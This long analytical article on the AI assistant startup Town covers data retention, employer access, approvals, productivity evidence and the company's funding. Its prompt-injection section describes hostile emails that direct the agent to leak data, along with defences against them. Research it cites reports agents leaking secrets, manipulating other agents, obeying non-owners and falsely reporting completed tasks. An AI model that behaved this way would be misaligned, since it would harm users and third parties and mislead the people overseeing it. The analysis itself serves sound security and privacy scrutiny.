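Town deletes its record of each session after 15 days, so a thief who broke in would find two weeks of most users' sessions instead of two years. Greze said Town makes an exception for a special kind of session, which it keeps indefinitely because the user may have asked the Townie in it to remember something.

The 15-day limit doesn't cover everything Town stores. The personal wiki has to last longer because it holds the Townie's information about its user. Under its privacy policy, Town keeps personal information for as long as the customer has an account, and afterwards for as long as it may have a legitimate need for it. Greze said the wiki is meant to leave out most private details. Even so, a thief would probably learn more from a few pages summarising somebody's work and relationships than from an ordinary session.

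Greze also said that Town encrypts all its data, and that staff can't open a session to investigate a fault unless the user ticks a box on the support request. Encryption stops anyone without the key from reading stolen files, but it doesn't limit what the Townie can do, because Town's software has to decrypt an email before a language model can read it.

Some of the text also goes to other companies. Besides the AI labs, the vendors Town listed in August include Meta for WhatsApp messages, Linq for texts, and Vapi for phone calls and their transcripts. Most of them receive data only if the customer uses the related feature, so a cautious customer can share data with fewer companies by leaving those features off.

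Town's statements about training AI models on customers' data are harder to reconcile. Dina reported that, by default, Town does not train a model on anything a customer connects. But the privacy policy lets Town train its own models on personal information, except data from Google accounts, unless the user turns this off in the settings. Business customers have separate agreements, and an organisation that opts out does so for all its members. Town's contracts also forbid the outside AI labs to train on customers' text, and Town says it has verified this with each lab.

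The policy allows Town to train, but that doesn't mean it does. A company with its own agreement, or a person who connects only Gmail, seems well protected. A self-employed accountant with an Outlook inbox should check the setting.

In October, Town said that customers own the context their Townies build and can take it with them if they leave. Under its standard terms, users own their "Memory Data", which covers preferences, communication style and working patterns, but may not be able to export it to another platform. Larger customers may have negotiated better terms.

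Dina also reported that Town is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant. SOC 2 is an auditing standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its systems, including who can reach customer data and how quickly people lose access when they leave. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of these controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, while privacy, confidentiality, availability and the accuracy of processing are optional. The report lists the subjects covered and any controls that failed, so a prospective customer should ask to see it.

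Such an audit might well catch an engineer who has database access they don't need. But it can't establish whether Omar's Townie should tell Priya's about a delayed shipment, because the auditor tests the company's procedures, while a language model makes that decision by reading one particular request.

### What employers may read

Under Greze's unusual rule for workplaces, the employer owns a worker's conversations with their Townie but may not read them. The employer also owns the emails, documents and Notion pages that the Townie uses, and can read those. Greze said that Town's agreement with large customers states this explicitly, and that these customers have no way to look at the conversations or ask Town for them. Some customers had pressed for access. He compares the conversations to a chat with a coworker in an office, which he thinks nobody should record for the boss.

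The rule makes the product more useful as well as more private, because people are unlikely to ask a Townie how to respond to a harsh performance review if they expect their manager to read the conversation.

This principle may not protect everyone, though. Greze was describing the agreements that Town signs with enterprises, and a firm without one falls under the standard terms. Town warns in those terms that a team's administrator may be able to "access, monitor, restrict, or remove" members' content "within the Team", including what users type and what the assistant answers. "Within the Team" may mean only material that members have shared, but the terms don't make this clear. A three-person company, the kind that Greze expects to pool its knowledge first, is probably on the standard terms. Greze doubts that the principle will ever change, but Town can change those terms at its sole discretion.

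Town may disclose confidential information when a court or the law requires it, but must warn the customer first if that is legal. For a company account, the customer is presumably the employer, so the worker might not hear about it. The privacy policy also allows disclosure to law enforcement, government authorities and private parties in a lawsuit.

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". An employer could argue that it doesn't control conversations it isn't allowed to read, and its opponent could answer that the employer owns them. It is unclear how a court would decide.

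Deletion after 15 days offers limited protection here, because a court can order a company to stop deleting. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*.

No judge is involved in an internal investigation, so Greze's rule should hold. A company investigating a harassment complaint could read the accused manager's email, calendar and files. It would see that an offensive message was sent, but not whether the manager dictated it or the Townie chose the wording. The company could ask the manager to show the conversation with the Townie, and a manager who fears for their job may not feel free to refuse.

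When one employee's Townie answers another's, the record of the exchange involves both employees, and Town has not said which of them may read it.

### Prompt injection

A user's instructions and emails both reach a language model as text. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in an email or document, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Greze's example is an email asking the Town agent to send Newton's Social Security number to an untrusted website. An office worker would see that the stranger has no right to ask for it, and a good model usually does too. But an attacker can send thousands of emails and needs only one to work.

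In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. An email could make Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Town's *Security*, a help page written before the October features, describes a defence based on what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". To steal data through an agent this way, an attacker needs one that can read private information, read text from strangers, and send data out. If a routine that runs without approval would have all three abilities, Town disables its tools for sending data out. These include tools for creating a calendar event with guests and editing a Google Sheet, which look harmless but can carry text to another person.

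This is a strong defence because it works even when the model is tricked. It is also inconvenient, because people want to hand over jobs such as reading a customer's email and booking the meeting. A routine that does this has all three abilities, so it would have to wait for approval.

Town also scans the instructions that users save for their routines and rejects those containing known dangerous phrases. That may stop somebody from sharing a malicious routine, but it won't catch a hostile email that arrives after the instructions are saved. Defences that try to recognise attacks also have a poor record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near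 zero.

### How Townies came to write to outsiders

This danger was the reason for Greze's August rule that Townies could not email outsiders themselves and that a person had to approve anything that left Town. Two months later, the company announced that Townies do write to outsiders.

Town's *Email*, a help page, shows how the two fit together. When a Townie writes to somebody else from its user's address, it still produces a draft and waits for approval by default. There are now two ways around this:

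- **Copying in the Townie.** A user writing to a customer can copy in the Townie and ask it to find half an hour next week. The Townie then replies to everyone from its own town.com address, proposes times, sends the invitation and follows up if the customer goes quiet. The user consents once, by copying it in, and can end its involvement by replying STOP.
- **Listing recipients.** The opt-in list of people a Townie may email without asking can also contain an asterisk, which stands for anyone at all. The user then chooses "Always allow".

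Townies still need approval to send email by default, as they did in August, but this is no longer a strict rule because a user can now waive approval for all email addresses. The policy on texts is less clear, since Town has not explained what approval a Townie needs before it texts an outsider.

The new features are also hard to reconcile with the defence against prompt injection. A Townie copied into a thread with a customer reads the customer's messages, can consult its user's calendar, and can reply to the customer. If it can also search the user's mail, it has the full trifecta, and the customer is best placed to exploit it. Town could reduce the risk by letting a copied-in Townie see only which hours are free. It is unclear whether Town does this, or how the block on dangerous combinations of tools has worked since October.

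Outsiders may not realise they are dealing with software. By default, a Townie copied into an email signs with just its name, such as "Pepper", and no cartoon picture. A small grey footer includes the word "Townie", but the user can hide it. When a Townie drafts an email from the user's address, the line naming the Townie is off by default. A job candidate might therefore tell Pepper about an illness, thinking a human assistant will handle it discreetly.

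### Passing on only what the setting allows

The candidate's illness illustrates what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the idea that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting in which somebody gave it. Patients expect their doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist, but not with their employer. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Changing any one of these can turn a normal exchange into a breach.

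Town's rule that a Townie shares only what its user would share is close to this, but it leaves out the other people involved. Omar might tell Priya which factory caused the delay, even though the supplier told him in confidence. His Townie would follow Town's rule and still break the supplier's trust. Ordinary access rights wouldn't prevent this, because Omar is allowed to read the email and Priya is allowed to talk to Omar.

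*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models make such judgements. It gave the assistant stored memories of invented users, with more than 100 personal facts about each, and set tasks for which some facts were necessary and others inappropriate. The leakiest model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. Models that leaked fewer facts often did the task less well, because they also left out facts that belonged in the answer.

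The leaks also built up with use. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing. Trying out a Townie for an afternoon is therefore not enough to conclude that it is discreet.

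*MAGPIE*, by Juneja, Pasupulati, Albalak and colleagues (2025), comes closer to Town's team features. It contains 200 tasks in which several agents hold private information and must reach a solution together, with no attacker involved. Even when explicitly told to keep the information private, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. Gemini also manipulated other agents in 38.2% of cases. The researchers deliberately made the tasks hard by requiring agents to use their secrets to reach a solution without revealing them, which a question about a delivery date rarely requires.

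Buyers' and sellers' agents have more reason to deceive each other. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, for example to order a meal or hire a builder. Some businesses cheated with invented credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were so vulnerable to prompt injection that all their payments went to the cheating businesses.

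Even when the businesses were honest, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering a better product. A Townie that collects three quotes from suppliers could also favour the first to arrive.

The difference between Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also matters for Town because the company sends different requests to different models. A customer's protection may depend on which model processes a hostile email.

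Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents real email accounts, chat, files and the ability to run programs for *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some in good faith and some trying to cause trouble. The agents sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners. One refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked for that instead. The study describes 11 cases and doesn't measure how often such failures happen, but the forwarded email shows that an agent can refuse a direct request for private information and still disclose it in response to an indirect one.

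The models in the 2025 experiments are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably leak less. Training can also reduce leaks. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan, Abdelnabi and colleagues used only about 700 invented examples to train models to reason about contextual integrity. The trained models disclosed much less information inappropriately while still doing their tasks, and they also did better on a separate privacy test. This supports Greze's expectation that specially trained models will one day enforce a company's privacy policy, though these ones still leaked some information.

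### How small error rates add up

Suppose Townies judge 99% of their exchanges correctly, and that each exchange is independent. The chance of getting 200 in a row right is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. A team of ten would reach 200 exchanges in one working week if each person's Townie handled four a day.

| Exchanges judged correctly | Chance of at least one mistake in 200 | Average number of mistakes |
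|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 2 |
| 99.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 2% | 0.02 |

Real mistakes are not independent. A wrong note in somebody's wiki might spoil six exchanges in one morning, and then three weeks might pass without a problem. For the same average number of mistakes, a week without any would be more likely than the table shows.

Most mistakes would also do little harm. If one in 50 were serious, a team at 99% would have a serious mistake about every 25 weeks. Many managers would accept that rate of mistakes about delivery dates but few would accept it about salaries, so a company would do well to keep some subjects away from the Townies altogether.

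### What approvals catch and what they cost

Having a person check each exchange can sharply reduce the chance of a mistake. If reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, a Townie that is right 99% of the time becomes as reliable as one that is right 99.9% of the time. If they catch only half, the team still has a 63% chance each week of missing at least one mistake.

At 15 seconds each, clicking through 200 approvals a week takes the team of ten 50 minutes in total, or five minutes per person. They lose more time waiting for approvals, as Priya did while Omar was in his meeting.

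Approvals also work better against some kinds of failure than others. A user reading a draft can notice that it contains a confidential figure or is addressed to a stranger. But a meeting set for 3 p.m. instead of 4 p.m. looks fine unless the user checks the calendar, and the briefing about the wrong person would have looked fine too. Approvals are therefore weakest against the embarrassing mistakes that Greze considers most common. Town also has the Townie ask the user when it is unsure, but that doesn't help when the Townie is confident and wrong.

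People also stop reading the requests they approve. Town's *Modes*, an older help page, warns that approval "only works if you actually review the requests". In that version, approval mode required a click even to label or archive an email, which can teach people to click without looking. Users of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic was worried enough about tired users to build an automatic check that could replace many of the clicks. In Anthropic's own tests, the check missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

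Experienced users often stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so at least some of them were still watching. Watching works for a programmer who has the agent's work on the screen, but a Townie runs while its user is doing something else.

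A Townie offers to stop asking for permission after about ten approvals, which is a small sample. A Townie that gets one action in ten wrong still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, and one that gets one in 20 wrong has a 60% chance. Ten good results are enough to rule out a very unreliable routine, but not to show that a routine is safe enough to email customers unsupervised for a year. The user has to agree to the change, but has only the same ten results to judge by.

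After that, the audit log is the main check. For each action, Town records what the assistant did and when, what triggered it, the assistant's reasoning and the result. A user can trace a wrongly booked meeting to the email that caused it and correct the routine. The log is less useful for leaks, because nobody can take back an email that a competitor has read. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't, so a log should record what the software did and not just the model's own account.

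It would make sense to require approval based on how easily the user can undo an action. A Townie could then archive newsletters freely, but it would need approval to send new information to another person. Town's older advice was similar, telling users to keep approval on for any routine that sends email. The newer Auto setting leaves more of the decision about when to require approval to the model. The user carries most of the risk, because Town's standard terms make users solely responsible for what their agents do and limit Town's liability to $100 wherever the law allows.

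## Does waiting on colleagues hold work up, and does AI help?

A company has good reason to accept these risks only if its people lose a lot of time waiting for each other. In June, Town described mostly individual problems: mornings spent sorting the inbox, afternoons chasing follow-ups, and more than a dozen tools that mostly don't connect. The team features address waiting on colleagues, but Town doesn't appear to have published any measurement of how long its customers wait. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant.

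### How long people wait for an answer

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tracked 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Before getting any new tool, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email and 5.2 hours in video meetings, together more than 40% of a 40-hour week. These figures come from software logs, which are more reliable than people's own estimates. The email figure may still be a little high, because the software ended a session only after the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening an email. The firms also chose heavy users of Microsoft's office programs for the study.

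In the logs, emails waited an average of 16.4 hours for a reply, probably including nights. Workers replied to about 14 conversations a week. Even if all their email time had gone into those replies, each would have taken only about 52 minutes, so for most of the wait nobody was working on the message.

Such delays add up when a job passes through several people. At that average, a price quote that needs answers from three colleagues in turn takes about 49 hours, even if each answer takes two minutes to write. This supports Town's diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much work stops, because the person who asked usually does something else in the meantime. A day's wait also matters much more when a customer is about to choose another supplier than when nobody needs the answer until next month.

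### What Microsoft's assistant changed

The same study was a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise email chains, draft replies and write up meetings. Half of the workers got access for six months at some point between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the company's marketing team recruited the firms. Random assignment still makes the results fairly trustworthy, and some of them are unflattering to Copilot.

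| Measure | Average before the trial | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email per week | 11.7 hours | 3.6 hours less |
| Time in video meetings per week | 5.2 hours | No significant change |
| Wait before replying to an email | 16.4 hours | No significant change |
| Time to finish a jointly written document | 288 hours | 73 hours less |
| Time to finish a document written alone | 158 hours | No significant change |

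Regular users are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. Averaged across everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored it, the saving on email was 1.3 hours a week. The researchers got the larger figure of 3.6 hours by attributing the whole saving to the workers who became regular users because of the offer, about 36% of those offered it by these numbers. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

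Dillon and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that people can reorganise their own inboxes alone but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The email results fit this explanation well. Regular users dealt with about as many conversations as before in less time, and gained almost four hours a week of email-free time, in blocks of at least half an hour. Their colleagues waited just as long for replies as before.

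The companion report *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) suggests another possible explanation for the meetings. Automatic summaries may make meetings more useful, so people move more work into them, such as brainstorming, and the added time could cancel out the time saved. The researchers found no sign that people were attending different kinds of meeting, which makes this explanation less likely, though the logs didn't record what anybody discussed.

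The most encouraging result for Town is that jointly written documents were finished about three days sooner, a reduction of 25%. The researchers think Copilot may have helped the main author keep up with colleagues' edits and unfinished tasks. This suggests that an assistant serving one person can shorten some shared work without communicating with other assistants. The estimate is imprecise because fewer than 2,000 of the workers had such documents.

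### Why a trial of one person's assistant can't settle it

In the Copilot trial, only about one in eight of the median worker's close colleagues had the tool. Workers with a higher share of colleagues who had it didn't do significantly better, but even in that group the average share was only 37%. Dillon et al. warn that the trial may have been unable to detect an effect on teams.

Town has a stricter form of this problem, because a Townie can question only colleagues who also have one. If a third of a company's staff use Town, spread evenly, both people have a Townie in only about one pair in nine. A team that adopts Town together avoids the problem, so a fair test would randomly assign whole teams to connected or separate Townies. It would measure how long people wait for answers, how many people ask questions, and whether the answers are right.

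No independent study of this kind seems to exist for Town, whose team features were less than two months old in early December 2026. Newton asked Greze how he distinguishes products that make people more productive from those that only make them feel productive. Greze said people love the briefings before meetings, but he didn't know whether these save time or improve the meeting, since many users might not have done the research otherwise. He told Platformer he does know that people are willing to pay. That is evidence that individual users value their Townie, but it is weak evidence about how long their colleagues wait.

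The Copilot trial is also old. It ended about a year before models became, in Greze's view, good enough for this work, so a current assistant would probably save more time on email. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial, in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba. Access to an AI assistant had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. Customer service differs from office coordination, but Town would do well to use the same measure, because a colleague who quickly gets a wrong date from a Townie still has to wait for the right one later.

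### What workers and companies report

Greze estimates that AI takes over 10% to 20% of a knowledge worker's toil. This is close to what the Copilot trial found for email, where the average saving across everyone offered the tool was 11%. But he gave the same range for how much time AI would be saving 100 knowledge workers at accounting firms and local businesses in Cleveland, Ohio. The two claims imply different savings. If toil fills ten hours of a 40-hour week, 10% of the toil is one hour, while 10% of the week is four.

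*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026, suggests that few workers save that much time. A third used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, a fifth of a 40-hour week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The survey covers all kinds of work, including jobs with little of the toil Greze means. In professional services, half of workers said they saved at least an hour a week. The researchers don't sell an AI assistant, but they relied on people's own estimates and an online sample that wasn't random.

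Regular use of AI at work is still limited. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's page of results from its random-sample surveys. The most common uses were writing and editing (51% of users) and search or research (49%), which people can do alone. In November, Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration. The pattern is much the same as in Microsoft's logs from two years earlier, though these newer results cover many different tools.

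Gallup also reports that in May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that have adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 65% includes everyone who saw any benefit, while the 14% includes only those with the strongest opinion. A fairer comparison with the 14% is the 17% who called the effect on their own productivity "extremely positive".

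The evidence on company profits is similar and has similar problems. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their company's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although more companies were using AI widely. Of the people who answered the productivity question, 72% were top executives or senior managers, and only 13% had no management role.

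Waiting on colleagues could explain part of this gap, since work that one person finishes early may sit in the next person's inbox. There are simpler explanations too. A saving of 1.3 hours is about 3% of a working week, and it adds nothing to profit if the company pays the same salary and sells no more. AI also costs money to run, and about one respondent in five said that these costs limited their company's use of it. Tinkoff and colleagues recommend redesigning how work moves through a company, which is close to Town's argument, but McKinsey also sells advice on how to do that.

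### Which delays an assistant could remove

An email can wait 16 hours because nobody has looked up a date, or because a manager hasn't made up their mind. Dillon and colleagues couldn't see what the messages said, so their figures don't separate the two. The difference matters a great deal for Town. Priya and Omar's late monitors could give rise to several kinds of delay:

| What is missing | Example | What a Townie could do |
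|---|---|---|
| A fact | When will the monitors arrive? | Find the date and pass it on, if Omar would share it |
| A free time | When can four people discuss the delay? | Compare calendars and propose a time |
| A decision | Should the clinic get a discount? | Gather the order history and put the choice to the manager |
| An agreement | Sales wants to promise a date and operations refuses | Summarise both positions |
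| Authority | Nobody in the thread may pay for faster freight | Work out who may, and ask them |

A Townie could remove most of the wait when someone needs a fact or a time to meet. When someone needs a decision, it can save the manager some preparation, but the manager still has to choose and may be putting it off because the choice is unpleasant. A summary may even sharpen a disagreement if each side sees for the first time how far apart they are.

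Suppose a job involves three waits of 16 hours, one after another. If two are for facts and one is for a decision, Townies that answer the factual questions immediately cut the total wait from 48 hours to 16. If two are for decisions, 32 hours remain. A customer support team probably often waits for facts, while a law firm negotiating a merger waits more for decisions.

Firms can also avoid some waits for facts without connected assistants. In *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, Hale (2026) reported in July that employees increasingly ask AI questions they once asked colleagues. AI can answer questions about general knowledge and anything the company has written down where everyone can search. If Omar's firm recorded shipping dates in a shared database as soon as they changed, Priya's own Townie could find the new date there. Town's team features are most useful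 where people keep such facts in their inboxes, as they often do in small firms.

### Would easier questions mean more of them?

At present Priya has a small reason to think before asking Omar a question, because she has to write the message and he may be annoyed. If her Townie asks for her, that reason mostly disappears. She benefits from each extra question, but it takes Omar's time whenever his Townie needs his approval.

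Suppose an ordinary question takes Omar ten minutes and an approval takes 15 seconds. If every question needed only a click, he could receive up to 40 times as many without spending more time on them. But if half still need a proper answer, the average is just over five minutes, and roughly twice as many questions would cancel the saving. That increase seems plausible when software sends the questions. Interruptions also disrupt work for longer than they last, so 20 approvals scattered over a day could be worse for him than one ten-minute question.

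The evidence on this is mixed. Making email easier didn't lead Copilot users to reply to more conversations, at least over six months and with few colleagues using the tool. They attended slightly more recurring meetings, but their total meeting time didn't rise. In the Northeastern survey, where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had come to expect more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Lazer and colleagues can't show that AI caused the difference, since demanding employers may also be quicker to adopt it.

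Moore (2026), in *The goal can't simply be AI usage*, reported in November on a finding that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes extra a day. Heavy workloads could also lead people to use AI, since those with too much to do have the most reason to try it. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that time saved automatically becomes free time. Greze doesn't expect it to either. He said an assistant who saves 20% of the week is not "on vacation" for that time but moves on to other work.

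A company could limit the number of questions by having Townies collect several and ask them together, or by showing each person how many their Townie has sent. Both would bring back some of the delay that Town wants to remove, but that is probably worthwhile for questions that aren't urgent.

### Executive assistants

Executive assistants spend much of their time dealing with the delays that Townies handle best, such as finding a time that suits four people. Greze argues, optimistically, that Town leaves assistants more time for work that needs a person. If each assistant can support more managers, companies may also give one to managers who never had one.

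Companies might instead employ fewer assistants, as Greze conceded, if demand for support doesn't grow enough. If each assistant supports three managers rather than two, a company with 12 managers needs four assistants instead of six. To keep all six, it would need another six managers who want one, an increase of half. Support would cost a third less per manager, which might persuade some companies to offer it to more managers.

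Today's software probably doesn't save enough time for an assistant to go from two managers to three without working longer. That would require cutting the work for each manager by a third. Greze thinks AI now saves 10% to 20%, which would let an assistant support about 2.2 to 2.5 managers. A company with one or two assistants can't easily cut part of a job, so it may just get better support. A large company with 50 assistants could leave jobs unfilled as people retire.

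AI has so far led to fewer job losses than forecast. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. Thirty-nine percent expect a reduction in the following year. These figures cover all kinds of staff, so companies could cut assistants' jobs long before the total changes much.

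Greze told Platformer that an executive assistant "feels safer to me than a secretary", and compared the jobs at risk to shoeing horses. He didn't explain the distinction, but presumably a secretary spends more of the day scheduling and typing, while an executive assistant also judges who must see the boss today and who can wait. He was more confident about people who schedule surgery and remind patients of changes to their medication. Some of them use Town, and he said they now spend more time talking to frightened patients. Whether they keep that time depends on their employers, who could instead give each scheduler more patients.

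## Who funded Town, and what does the $1 billion valuation rest on?

No independent study has measured how much time Town saves, but investors have put $181 million into the company. According to Sacra, First Round Capital led the $18 million seed round, joined by Alt Capital, Conviction and several angel investors (individuals who invest their own money). StartupIntros' *Seed funding round for Town raising $18M in March 2025* dates the round to a few months after Greze and Vincent founded the company. Town may still have been building software for tax preparers then, in which case the seed investors were betting mostly on the founders.

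Fifteen months later, a16z led the $55 million Series A, which Town announced in June. Forerunner joined and the three seed firms invested again, bringing the total raised to $73 million. In October, Forerunner and Menlo led the $108 million Series B. First Round and a16z invested again, and Dina lists five other firms: Better Tomorrow Ventures, Precedent.vc, Scribble Ventures, Serena Ventures and Sparked Ventures. Seven angel investors also joined, including Scott Belsky and Josh Silverman.

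As an existing shareholder, Forerunner was better informed about the price than an outsider but less neutral, because a higher price in October raised the paper value of the shares it had bought in June. Menlo does not appear among Town's earlier investors, so its willingness to pay the same price is better evidence that outsiders found $1 billion reasonable.

### How the lead investor changed

Neither firm was the first choice to lead the round. On 27 August, *Amid Personal Assistant Investor Frenzy, Town Nears $1 Billion Valuation* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2026) reported that Index Ventures was in talks to lead it. That same week, news broke that Index was also co-leading a $250 million round in Instinct, a startup that makes a consumer personal assistant.

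A week later, Alex Konrad of Upstarts Media reported that Index had withdrawn from the Town round after Instinct objected. He put the round at $90 million and called the reversal unusual for such a sought-after deal. A source confirmed to Renbarger and Newcomer that Forerunner and Menlo were taking over. Town raised $18 million more than Konrad's figure at the same $1 billion valuation, so losing Index doesn't seem to have hurt the round much.

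Founders have good reasons to object when an investor backs a rival. A lead investor usually sees a company's revenue, hiring plans and unreleased features, and often takes a seat on its board. Even a partner who never repeats a secret can't forget it when advising the other company. The two startups may also want the same engineer or large customer, and the investor has to decide which startup to introduce first. A venture firm can assign different partners to each company and stop them from sharing documents, but the founders have to trust that this works.

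Renbarger and Newcomer report a counterexample from an investor. Greylock, another venture capital firm, once backed both Facebook and LinkedIn, which could have fought over the same users, but people mostly used Facebook for friends and LinkedIn for their careers. Town and Instinct might separate in the same way, into work and private life, though they overlap more than that suggests. Greze's own Townie also handles family business, and Instinct's assistants can coordinate plans with those of a user's coworkers. Also, one success is weak evidence of how often such arrangements go wrong.

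Conviction backed both companies. It invested in Town's seed round and Series A, and it led an early round in Instinct, according to Keenable's *Instinct has completed at least two funding rounds* (2026), a summary of reporting by Forbes. SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) also names Conviction among Instinct's early investors. So Instinct had already accepted money from a firm with a stake in Town. Index may have been different because it was about to lead a new round and learn Town's current plans, while Conviction's stake in Town was older and smaller. Conviction isn't on the published list of Series B investors, and the reason isn't public.

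### Instinct's rise to $10 billion

Instinct's valuation rose very quickly. Conviction's early round valued the company at $50 million. In early August, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins led a $75 million round at more than $500 million, and by the end of the month Index and Benchmark were investing at $2.5 billion. The product was still in early access on 28 September, when Instinct announced another $1 billion from Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue at a $10 billion valuation, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*.

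The shares Index bought at a $2.5 billion valuation were therefore worth more than three times as much on paper a month later. Its choice between the two startups looks sensible so far, although the gain is only on paper and the next buyer may offer less.

Instinct has no revenue, according to Sacra, because the assistant is free. The company says users' purchases through the assistant are approaching $1 billion, about half of them for travel, and it plans to charge a fee on each transaction. A 2% fee on $1 billion of purchases a year would bring in $20 million, and $10 billion would be 500 times that.

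The gap between Town's valuation and Instinct's mostly shows how eager investors were to own a personal assistant company that summer. Town looks cheap by comparison, with paying customers and a tenth of the valuation. Instinct's later jump to $10 billion can't have set Town's price, which was already under discussion when Instinct was worth $2.5 billion. Instinct's earlier jump, from $500 million to $2.5 billion within a month, probably helped raise it.

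### What Town says about its growth

Town supports its valuation with several growth figures, all from the company or its chief executive. Each lacks a number that readers need to judge it.

| Claim | Who made it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ARR reached seven figures within weeks of launch | Town, in October | The amount |
| Paying customers have grown fourfold since July | Town, in October | How many there were in July |
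| Paying teams have grown ninefold since July | Town, in October | How many there were, and how large they are |
| 99% of users who had built an automation stayed for two months | Town, in June | How many had built one, and what counts as staying |
| Net revenue retention is "really high" | Greze, in August | The percentage |

Growing fourfold in about three months means growing nearly 60% a month, which is fast but much easier from a small base. One popular recommendation can take a company from 500 paying customers to 2,000, but going from 5,000 to 20,000 usually takes a repeatable way of finding customers.

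The ninefold growth in teams is more interesting, because Town's future depends on selling to them. If Town counts each team as one paying customer, teams' share of paying customers has more than doubled since July. Most of the growth in teams came before Town announced that Townies could question each other, so the new features can't explain much of it. Teams were apparently buying Town for its older functions, such as shared routines.

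The 99% retention figure sounds the most impressive but is the weakest evidence. Lazarus reported it on the day of the public launch, so it covers people who had used Town during private testing, some of whom may not have been paying. It also includes only users who had built at least one custom automation, and who had therefore already decided that the product was worth some effort.

The 99% retention figure covers only users who had built an automation, so Town's overall retention could be much lower. If 2,000 of its roughly 10,000 users in June had built one and 99% of them stayed, while only half of the other 8,000 did, Town would have kept 5,980 people, or about 60%. The figure also doesn't show that Town could keep the others by persuading them to build something, because people who already like a product are more likely to build on it. And if Town counts a person as active whenever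 one of their routines runs, someone who had forgotten about a routine would still count as active.

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually a year before. It includes upgrades and cancellations but leaves out new customers. If ten people pay $50 a month, two cancel and three others double their spending, monthly revenue rises from $500 to $550. Net revenue retention is then 110%, even though a fifth of the customers have left.

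Greze told Platformer that Town was spreading within companies, which would raise the measure. But Town had been open to the public for only about two months. Its first public customers won't complete a year until June 2027, and Town can't know before then how many will renew.

### The valuation as a multiple of revenue

Investors often divide a startup's valuation by its annual recurring revenue (ARR) to compare it with other companies. Town says only that its ARR is "seven figures," which means at least $1 million but less than $10 million. The table shows how many individual subscribers would produce each amount at $54 a month, the middle of the range that most customers pay.

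| ARR | $1 billion as a multiple of ARR | Equivalent subscribers at $54 a month |
|---|---|---|
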